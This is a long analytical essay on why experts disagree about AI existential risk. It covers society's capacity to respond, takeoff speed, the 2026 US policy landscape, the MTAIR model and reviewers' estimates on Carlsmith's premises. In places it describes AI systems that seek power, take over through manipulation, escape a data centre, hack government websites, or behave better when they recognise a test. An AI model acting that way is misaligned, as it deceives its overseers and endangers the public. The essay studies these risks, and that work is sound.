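Harms predicts that the company that builds the first AGI won't make careful testing a priority. This is partly a forecast about civilizational adequacy, which is how well developers, governments and the public would recognise the danger from AI and act on it. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy can still expect disaster because they doubt that anyone will insist on doing it properly. People can also be hopeful despite thinking alignment is very hard, if they expect governments to halt AI development until researchers have solved it.

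### Four things that have to go right

To respond well to a danger, people have to notice it, agree that it is real, be able to do something about it, and then do it competently. If a dam above a town begins to crack, an engineer has to find the crack, and the town council has to believe her. Someone must have the legal right to lower the reservoir and a working valve to do it with. The crew must then let the water out slowly enough not to flood the town.

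The town floods if any step fails, so good odds at each step can still leave poor odds overall. If each step had an 80% chance of going well once the earlier ones had, all four would go well about 41% of the time. Two people who both expect society to fail may also expect different failures. One may think the council won't believe the engineer, while the other thinks nobody ever installed a valve.

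### Yudkowsky's standard for AI projects

Yudkowsky's doubts about institutions go beyond AI. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argued that institutions can keep failing at something important even when people inside them see the failure. Those who could fix it may gain nothing by doing so, or the fix may require several groups to change at once.

The same year, an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like. He answered in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which describes several levels of performance on each dimension. The table shows some of his requirements for the "adequate" level.

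| Dimension | What an adequate project needs |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone on the governing board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | All staff accept secrecy, and they see only what they need for their work |
| Operational security | Even a major government couldn't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | The leaders put not destroying humanity ahead of their other good ideas |
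| Alignment mindset | The technical leader can invent new safety measures and has almost unlimited backing |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

In 2017 he thought no project was even close to adequate. He considered alignment mindset the hardest dimension, because people who lack it have trouble recognising it in others. A new AI project founded by a worried billionaire or government will therefore probably be inadequate too.

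A project needs several of these qualities to make use of extra time. Yudkowsky expected that for at least a year the leading project's AGI would not yet be safe enough to use, but anyone with the code could remove its safeguards and destroy the world. A careful project would need a lead over its rivals to get through that period, and would lose the lead if the code leaked.

Christiano made a similar point in November 2026. In the interview that thezvi discusses, he worried that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, someone might well steal the system or the methods behind it. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect what they have. According to Patel's summary of his view in *Paul Christiano* (2026), companies without that protection could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

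Society's response is less clearly a crux for Yudkowsky. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He said technical, and that everybody would still die even if the social situation were vastly improved. But his reason was partly social. He thought that a handful of cooperating projects, or even of major governments, couldn't stop someone else from building AGI three months or two years later, unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it. If the whole world enforced a ban, researchers would have much longer to solve the technical problem. So society's response could be a crux for him, but only at a level of cooperation far beyond what he expects.

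### Doubts that Christiano shares

Christiano also doubts that the world would respond productively even if everyone agreed about the danger. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he gives two reasons to expect agreement to come late. When people think about AI accidents, they turn to risks that seem more realistic and less like science fiction, which are much less likely to be existential. They also face social and political pressure to discuss how AI shifts power among existing groups.

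Christiano said he broadly agreed with a reader who had found hope in how well some governments first responded to Covid. He thought a response could well be useless but had a decent chance of being useful. Another reader cited Australia as a further success. By the time of the 2022 discussion, Australia had lost 0.37 people per thousand to Covid, compared with 3.0 per thousand in the United States.

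This comparison is less encouraging for AI than it first appears. Australia could protect its own people by closing its borders, whatever other countries did, but closed borders wouldn't protect them from an AI that took over after escaping from an American data centre. The governments whose responses matter most are those of the few countries with leading AI developers, and the first reader's example of incompetence was the United States, which has several of these developers. But it also helps that there are so few of these countries, because a good response from the United States and China would address most of the danger even if other governments did nothing.

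A third reader thought people might also fail to use the help that moderates expect from AI. An aligned AI might find a way to defend the world against a dangerous one, but its owners might not trust it to secure their nuclear weapons. They might also forbid a defence that broke the law or crossed national borders, while a misaligned AI would act without permission.

### Would extra time help?

If institutions would waste extra time, takeoff speed has little effect on how well society responds. If an agency has no power to stop a training run, a longer run doesn't give it that power. Companies that race each other for one year may have the same reasons to race for ten. Byrnes allows for a couple of years between the first signs of a sharp left turn and its completion, but expects people to waste them.

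US politics offers a small example of an obstacle that time alone wouldn't remove. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and their leader in the House had not ruled out a special panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Committee leaders would have the same motive in a slow takeoff.

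People can also agree about the response while disagreeing about speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought that civilization needs a plan that makes sense, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. The conversation also covered the possibility that a pause now would be wasted, because people don't yet understand what is at stake and might not know what to do with the time.

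Others argue that, given more time, society would see warnings and act on them. Some participants in the forecasting study lowered their estimates of the risk because of policy news, which makes sense only if they thought governments could make a difference. The statistician Nate Silver has predicted, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to a system such as banking or aviation would rapidly change which policies people are willing to consider. A slow takeoff leaves more time for such a disruption before any AI can take over.

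The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks, with low confidence, that the alarms are growing at about the rate needed to scare governments into an agreement. The blogger cites the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and says it "wasn't hopelessly far from working". But the plan failed, and a real nuclear deal took much longer. If an AI agreement also takes many years to negotiate, whether it arrives in time could depend on takeoff speed.

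A faster takeoff might also produce a stronger response, because a sudden advance may frighten people who could get used to gradual change. In October 2026 AI produced a surge of mathematical results that Christiano thought surpassed the previous decade's advances. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told his lecture audience that many people had found this an extremely alarming warning shot. The same results spread over ten years might have alarmed far fewer people.

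### A slow world that fails and a fast world that copes

Suppose AI takes fifteen years to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. In the third year, AI agents shut down a hospital network, and nearly everyone agrees governments must act. Legislators pass a law that requires safety audits but lets companies choose their own auditors. By the eighth year, two agencies are in court over which of them may stop a training run, while hospitals, banks and armies have come to depend on these AI systems. In the twelfth year, auditors find that new models behave better when they recognise a test, but no country wants to be the first to stop. In the fifteenth year, a company uses methods from the fifth year to check an AI capable of taking over, then releases it.

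People in this world noticed the danger early and mostly agreed about it. They failed because nobody had clear authority to act and they chose poor safeguards. They would probably have failed even with another five years.

Suppose the same change would take only ten months, but the governments of the two countries with leading developers have prepared for it. They know where the large clusters of AI chips are and have inspectors inside the companies. They have agreed to halt training if AI begins to do most AI research without human supervision. In the second month the inspectors report that this has happened. Within a week both governments order a halt, and each sends inspectors to the other's data centres, which gives alignment researchers years to work.

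These governments also needed time, but before takeoff began. A long wait followed by a fast takeoff could suit them better than a slow takeoff that started tomorrow. Their response also changed the speed of the takeoff, which would have lasted ten months but stopped after two. A forecast of takeoff speed therefore has to include a guess about how people will respond, unless it assumes, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts do, that nobody deliberately slows development.

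Whether someone should expect takeoff speed to affect how well society responds depends largely on which step of the response they expect to fail. Someone who thinks governments would act well once convinced has good reason to care about speed, since a slow takeoff leaves more time to convince them. Someone who expects governments to lack the necessary powers, or to misuse them, has less reason to think a slow takeoff would help.

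### Risk at different levels of political will

In his lectures, Christiano gives even odds of an AI takeover, assuming the fastest possible development. But according to Wiblin's introduction, Christiano thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

The most detailed proposal for a strong response is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. AI Futures Project recommends this course and considers it plausible enough to aim for. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Kokotajlo describes it as about a decade of slower, more transparent development. People would use the time to solve alignment and to keep a few individuals or companies from gaining unprecedented power.

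Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors give it, or something similar, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would put the risk of catastrophe at about 15%. In 2022, Christiano put the risk of losing control at 20% for the future he then expected. These figures are all personal judgements, and the last two cover somewhat different outcomes, but Kokotajlo would apparently need something like a ten-year delay by two governments to be about as hopeful as Christiano was then.

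Yudkowsky's answer to the anonymous questioner implies a risk much higher than 15% even if cooperation improved vastly. If his view hasn't changed, he and Kokotajlo would still disagree sharply in a world that coped fairly well. Their remaining disagreement would be about how hard alignment is and how much cooperation it would take to stop everyone who might build a dangerous AI.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

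By late 2026 there was good evidence that people would notice a danger from AI. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked government websites in the United States and Australia and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a midterm exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

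However, people can be alarmed about AI without worrying about a takeover. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which many people dislike for their energy use and what they cost local residents. This fits Christiano's prediction that people would turn their attention to more ordinary risks. In the interview thezvi quotes, he also says that methods of risk assessment are probably too immature to reveal when an AI project is starting to go wrong.

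Political and business leaders have moved partway towards agreement. In 2025 David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would protect it from competitors. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported a call from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to slow the most advanced AI development, while President Trump was sceptical. Altman and Amodei still differ over who should enforce the limits. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to let regulators ban dangerous models and restrict AI's role in improving itself. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans. UA.News points out that they did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

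Anthropic has gone further on its own. In the same essay, Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were joining them. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. This is encouraging for moderates because a leading company chose to delay training without a law or a new disaster forcing it to.

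The delay is also much less than Christiano wants. He called for a pause in work on better algorithms, but Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic is not ready to stop alone either. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that some employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models even if competitors carried on, and that Amodei rejected the idea. Soares and the psychologist Steven Pinker were among those who signed a statement that month accusing Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Amodei says only a law can make every company comply.

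No such federal law existed at the end of November. The lawyer Tam explains in *United States*, a guide to the emerging rules, that the Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary safeguards, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with developers. Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

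California may soon claim much stronger powers over AI. In November a report commissioned by its governor recommended that the state be able to limit AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect promised to work on this with the legislature starting in January. Hashim and colleagues consider the states the best hope for fast action. They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks people underestimate how quickly Congress can move.

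Congress's proposals have become stronger. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have let the government block models but would also have overridden state AI laws. By 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious proposals to let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The White House had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This counts against the view that warnings achieve nothing, since much of the change came within a few months of alarming incidents.

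Passing a strong bill would still be difficult. Wiblin notes that Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so even if all of them voted for the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

The strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency limit how quickly AI's capabilities grow. The government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost as soon as the act passed, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft on the day Hashim and colleagues described it, those measures would begin in June 2028. By the most alarming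 forecasts they cite, AI could be training its own successors by the summer of 2027, about a year before the limits on capability growth began. The same delay would matter much less in a takeoff lasting ten years.

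## Maps of the hypotheses behind AI risk

Beliefs about takeoff and about society's response are hard to judge separately. A map shows how they combine by joining them with arrows, which a list can't do.

An early example, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), uses fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. But all its pathways involve AIs that repeatedly improve themselves, so it doesn't help people who disagree about whether AIs will do this. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) discusses ways to model the disagreement itself.

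### The 2019 diagram

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, which includes a diagram of disputed hypotheses. Many of the boxes contain a question, such as whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Arrows lead from the answers to other hypotheses, to scenarios and to approaches to safety research. Cottier and Shah warn that an arrow represents evidence or a loose relation, not a logical implication, so a reader can accept one box and still reject the next.

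Three of the 15 hypotheses Cottier and Shah explain are about takeoff. One is that AI's abilities will grow explosively on the way to the first goal-directed AGI, and another is that they will do so afterwards. The third is that an AI that improves itself is more likely than automated research spread across many systems. Cottier and Shah separate the first two because they expect different causes. A jump before AGI would probably come from a new algorithm, a new design or a large increase in resources, while a jump afterwards would probably come from self-improvement. Either jump would leave people fewer chances to correct course.

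The diagram also includes a gradual route to disaster, called "creeping failure". AI gains influence, and people tolerate each small problem because AI is profitable, until they depend on a system that can collapse or drift away from what they value. Cottier and Shah reserve the term "strong crux" for whether the first AGI will be a goal-directed agent, rather than for takeoff. They think the answer strongly affects whether a single mistake in alignment would be fatal.

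Fast takeoff was central to the early arguments for AI risk, but Cottier and Shah report that support for it had apparently fallen a great deal in the few years before 2019. They attribute the decline to essays by Christiano and Katja Grace, but couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or newcomers had brought different views.

Readers who commented on *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* pointed out gaps in its diagram. It has no box for timelines or for whether AI researchers will be careful without outside pressure. One of the diagram's makers agreed that the second was "a real crux". The diagram therefore can't show how takeoff compares with civilizational adequacy. Another reader noticed missing arrows, such as one showing that people would have better tools for correcting mistakes if AI develops as a collection of specialised services. This reader had begun to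 rebuild the diagram as a network that could hold probabilities.

### From a diagram to a model

A larger team was already trying to do this. In August 2021 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project began publishing a model based on the diagram. Its leaders were David Manheim, Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and Daniel Eth, who later studied software intelligence explosions with Davidson. Cottier was also on the team. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the index to the project's eight posts, describes the team's goals of mapping how the main hypotheses relate and turning the map into software that could use probabilities. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022.

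The team used Analytica, a program for building decision models as diagrams. Each node is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity, and modules group related nodes together. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change the estimate of the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second. For instance, if human-level AI is coming soon, it probably needs few further breakthroughs, so an arrow runs from its arrival date to the number of breakthroughs needed.

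The model begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. These feed into modules on how people might build human-level AI and how its abilities might then grow. (The team's term is "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all economically relevant mental work.) Other modules cover whether training might produce AIs with goals of their own and what safety research could achieve. The last modules lead to four outcomes, which *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* treats as points from which existential catastrophe is very likely:

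- **Decisive advantage:** one project or coalition with harmful goals gains enough power to neutralise all opposition.
- **Slow-rolling catastrophe:** many AIs pursue flawed versions of what people want, and civilization goes irreversibly wrong.
- **Correlated automation failure:** many misaligned AIs seek influence and together take power from humans.
- **Extreme competition:** AIs do what their users ask, but rivalry between people destroys most of what they value.

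### Four parts of takeoff

The chapter on takeoff, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, by Sammy Martin and Eth, divides it into four questions. The first is whether there will be an intelligence explosion. The second is whether abilities will jump around human level for some other reason, which the chapter calls a discontinuity. The third is how fast the economy will grow once human-level AI has matured, and the fourth is whether many projects will have comparable AIs. The chapter gives the team's understanding of how three people, and someone who doubts that AI will bring explosive change, would answer:

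| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Doubter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Keeps accelerating, with no significant doublings along the way | Keeps accelerating, with complete doublings of about a year along the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
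| Many comparable AIs? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this reading, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion and accelerating growth. They disagree most clearly about whether there will be a sudden jump and whether one project will get far ahead. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in 2008, expects an economy that doubles every few weeks or months even without an intelligence explosion. If "fast takeoff" means only rapid economic growth, all three expect one.

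### One path to catastrophe

If software, not hardware, is the last thing missing for human-level AI, the following path leads from assumptions about intelligence to a decisive advantage.

1. Making an AI slightly more intelligent is not especially difficult around human level.
2. Human-level AI therefore probably needs few further breakthroughs. The team's provisional definition of "few" is at most two new approaches on the scale of deep learning and nine smaller advances.
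3. If few remain, the last one may cover a large part of the distance, so the first human-level AI may be far more capable than any earlier system.
4. One project presumably makes this jump first, so it starts with no close rivals.
5. Further improvements don't become rapidly harder, intelligence has no ceiling just above human level, and progress depends more on good thinking than on slow physical processes. AI research by AI then leads to an intelligence explosion, and economic growth keeps accelerating.
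6. Faster growth tends to widen the project's lead. Faster progress in AI also gives people less time to notice and correct its misbehaviour.
7. If the AI is misaligned and seeks influence, and neither governments nor other AIs stop it, it gains a decisive advantage and causes a catastrophe.

People can disagree with several steps on this path. Someone who thinks many breakthroughs remain has less reason to expect the jump in step 3, but can still expect the explosion in step 5. The team considers the last assumption in step 5 a significant crux that needs more detail, because many physical processes might hold back research.

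In the model's simple estimate, growth could give a project a decisive advantage if the project outgrew the rest of the world before its rivals caught up. A project that started with 0.1% of world output would need ten doublings to pass 50% if the rest of the economy stood still. With a one-year lead, it would succeed if its output doubled every month, but not if it doubled every year.

A project might not need half of world output, though. The team points out that Hitler took control of Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, and that Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his conquests, not before them. An AI good at manipulation might gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff. The team therefore allows a very wide range for the lead a project would need.

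### Where takeoff matters in the model

The table shows which later parts of the model depend on takeoff.

| Later part of the model | Does takeoff feed it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting course after human-level AI arrives | Yes | Faster progress leaves less time to catch and fix misbehaviour |
| How many projects have comparable AIs | Yes | A jump favours whoever gets there first, and fast growth makes catching up harder |
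| Decisive advantage | Yes | Faster growth tends to widen the leader's lead |
| Society's dependence on AI | Yes | The more AI speeds up the economy, the more likely people are to become dependent on it |
| Aligning AI before it reaches human level | Not directly | This depends mainly on whether safety research succeeds |
| AI that seeks influence | Not directly | This depends on whether AI is agent-like and whether it learns to deceive |
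| Harmful goals among the people running the leading project | Not directly | This can cause a catastrophe even if the AI is aligned with them |
| Extreme competition | Only indirectly | This needs neither misaligned AI nor dependence on it, but it can't happen if one project has a decisive advantage |

This is the project's best evidence that takeoff is a separate crux. Someone could keep the same views about AI's goals and about safety research, change their mind only about takeoff, and have reason to change their estimate of the risk. The structure also suggests that this change would be small if researchers align AI on the first critical try, because speed matters less when there is much less to correct afterwards.

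However, a slower takeoff makes it more likely that nobody gains a decisive advantage, and the model's other three outcomes can happen only in that case. It also helps to prevent two of those outcomes by giving people longer to correct misaligned AIs and making dependence on them less likely. It does less to prevent the third, extreme competition, because aligned AIs can still serve rival groups. The diagram alone can't show whether a slower takeoff raises or lowers the total risk.

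Takeoff also isn't independent of the other nodes, because they share some inputs. One is whether the first human-level AI is a computer copy of a human brain. According to the takeoff chapter, this is a likely case of a sudden jump, since a copy that is 99% complete probably has far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. But the chapter on failure modes suggests that such AIs would be more likely to advance safety faster than capabilities. So the same assumption makes takeoff more sudden and gives people a better chance of correcting course.

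The model separates sudden jumps from economic growth, but not cleanly enough to distinguish sharp capability generalization from economic takeoff, because it treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity. The team illustrates the problem in notes below the takeoff chapter. Suppose extra computing power raises a language model's score on a test from 99% to 99.9%. The score follows the existing trend, but the earlier model could plan only a day ahead and do little more than write news articles, while the better one can plan a year ahead and run a company. Whether this counts as a jump depends on whether people look at the test score or at what the AI can do.

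The model also handles slow adoption poorly. It assumes that economic growth accelerates along with any intelligence explosion. The team says this part needs much more detail, since regulation and slow political processes could delay growth or cause periods of stagnation. The model is therefore a poor fit for Byrnes's scenario, in which superintelligence appears while the economy still looks much as it does today.

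### What the project didn't measure

MTAIR had not asked outside experts for probabilities when it published the last of its eight posts, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*. Englander said in a comment that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or started formal elicitation. The 2022 report describes software that can accept probabilities, but this does not mean the team had collected any from experts.

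The team had planned to collect these answers and run the model many times, drawing different values from each probability distribution, to estimate the chance of each outcome. But it first had to find out whether experts used terms the same way. Asking them when human-level AI will arrive is of little use if each defines it differently. The team devised an exercise in which people sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. It had tried the exercise only internally and still didn't know how to summarise the results clearly.

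The number of estimates would also have been a problem. If a node has four inputs, each with three possible answers, an expert who judged every combination separately would have to give at least 81 probabilities for that node alone. Formulas can reduce the number, but then the experts have to agree on the formulas.

Without such numbers, the map can show that takeoff matters, but not how much. Suppose two people agree on every arrow and on a 50% chance that the first dangerous AI will be misaligned. One thinks people would fail to correct it 90% of the time in a fast takeoff and 20% of the time in a slow one, so she puts the risk at 45% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow. The other thinks they would fail 90% and 80% of the time, so he puts the risk at 45% and 40%. Takeoff is an important crux only for her, even though they share the same map. MTAIR therefore can't rank the cruxes, and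 counting its arrows would be no better a guide to their importance than counting the items on Christiano's list.

A map can still help people find out where they disagree. The team thought the conceptual model might prove more valuable than any numbers. But the model's picture of the outcomes is rough, since it leaves out the chance of recovering from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which some powerful AIs are aligned and others aren't.

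### Later models

MTAIR later produced a quantified model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The model distinguishes uncertainty about the outcome from variation among experts, because AI experts disagree far more than, say, meteorologists forecasting rain. Its main argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis, says that Carlsmith attaches probabilities to a chain of premises. None of these premises is specifically about takeoff speed, so their probabilities can't supply the numbers missing from MTAIR's takeoff module.

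Participants in a workshop on the quantified model doubted that one series of steps could cover every kind of takeover, according to comments on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The model includes a stage at which AI causes $1 trillion in damage, which seemed unnatural for some of their scenarios, such as a quiet coup through manipulation or a sudden takeover by a self-improving AI. They also thought the order in which AI gains abilities might matter. If AI understands its own situation before it can plan well, people might catch its early attempts at manipulation and treat them as a warning.

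*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to map arguments, which is slow to do by hand. Meyer's system, AMTAIR, first turns a written argument into a structure of claims and then adds probabilities. He tested it on Carlsmith's argument, among others, and reports that it cut weeks of work to minutes, though the extraction is imperfect and he has done only preliminary checks. Its failures can be useful because they often reveal ambiguities in the original text. But the system can't recover estimates that a writer never made, such as how likely Yudkowsky would consider catastrophe in a slow takeoff.

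McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, did collect numbers from experts. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and produced 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views on AI risk. They then measured each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast of human extinction from AI. This allowed them to rank the questions, which MTAIR couldn't do. But they asked about measurable events, which may be good early signs of danger without revealing the belief on which someone's whole view depends.

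More recent work has not filled the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists takeoff and the spread of AI through the economy as related but distinct cruxes. It suggests that the gradual and rapid views of takeoff may be closer than they seem, because under many assumptions AI will already have transformed the world by the time it fully reaches human level.

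*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* builds numerical models of specific dangers, with cyberattacks as its main example. It uses experts' judgements to estimate how much AI would help attackers at each step, but it has not yet modelled a loss of control. One reader guessed in the comments that experts would give better estimates if asked directly about the final outcome. That may be true of forecasts, but a single answer wouldn't show how much the estimate depended on takeoff.

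## Probabilities assigned premise by premise

Estimating the risk from a chain of premises takes only one probability per step, whereas a map such as MTAIR's needs many conditional probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) built such a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, and gave his own probability for each step. Other researchers then gave theirs, so we can work out how much each step contributes to the gap between a pessimist's estimate and a moderate's.

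### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each premise has a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

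| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
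| 5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's main reason for doubting premise 2 is that collections of specialised systems could do the work without much planning. On premise 3, he expects developers to have trouble controlling an AI's objectives when they can select only for its behaviour, but he thinks training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He expects a good number of warnings before any trillion-dollar failure, so premise 4 requires people to respond badly to them. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and damage on that scale is still far short of disempowering everyone.

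He was unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. He would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to over 10%, but he didn't publish new numbers for the separate premises, so any comparison of them has to use the 2021 numbers.

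### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later helped write *AI 2027*; the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad; and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance. The table shows their answers alongside Carlsmith's, as percentages.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
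|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had chosen his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and arrived at 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%.

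Reviewers could give an overall estimate that differed from the product of the probabilities they assigned to the premises. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%, and no premise accounts for the 21-point difference.

Very low probabilities have an outsized effect on a product. Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty makes his total 400 times lower than it would be with Carlsmith's 40%. Raising Carlsmith's 40% to 100% would multiply Carlsmith's total by only 2.5. A reader of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggested that people should perhaps hesitate more before giving a premise a very low probability than a very high one.

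### Dividing the gap between Soares and Carlsmith

Soares, who also reviewed the report, is the clearest pessimist of the group. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave quick estimates for all six premises, which multiply to 69%, compared with Carlsmith's 5.1%.

Since each total is a product, the ratio between the totals is the product of the ratios for the separate premises. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

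log(Soares's total ÷ Carlsmith's total) = sum over the premises of log(Soares's probability ÷ Carlsmith's probability)

Each premise's share of the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two estimates for that premise, divided by the logarithm of the overall ratio, 13.4. For disempowerment, Soares's 95% is 2.375 times Carlsmith's 40%. The natural logarithm of 2.375 is 0.865 and that of 13.4 is about 2.60, so disempowerment accounts for 33% of the gap.

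| Premise | Soares | Carlsmith | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 85% | 65% | 1.31 | 0.27 | 10% |
| Incentives | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 0.22 | 9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 0.81 | 31% |
| High-impact failures | 95% | 65% | 1.46 | 0.38 | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 40% | 2.38 | 0.87 | 33% |
| Catastrophe | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 0.05 | 2% |
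| Total | 69% | 5.1% | 13.4 | 2.60 | 100% |

Disempowerment and alignment difficulty are the largest contributors and together make up almost two-thirds of the gap, but no single premise accounts for most of it. This fits Carlsmith's own explanation, which was that he had significant doubts about many premises on which Soares was over 90% confident, and that these doubts added up.

Carlsmith's total is about 13 times Garfinkel's, a ratio nearly as large as the one between Carlsmith and Soares. By the same calculation, alignment difficulty accounts for 39% of this gap, timelines for 30% and disempowerment for only 11%. For these three people at least, alignment difficulty is a large part of both gaps, but disempowerment matters much more in Carlsmith's disagreement with Soares, and timelines in his disagreement with Garfinkel.

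In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel said he was least convinced by the claim that most objectives would give an AI reason to seek power. He also expected future AI to consist of many separate systems working together, much as thousands of people and programs developed the International Space Station. He was more hopeful about a world where power-seeking could arise only from interactions between such systems.

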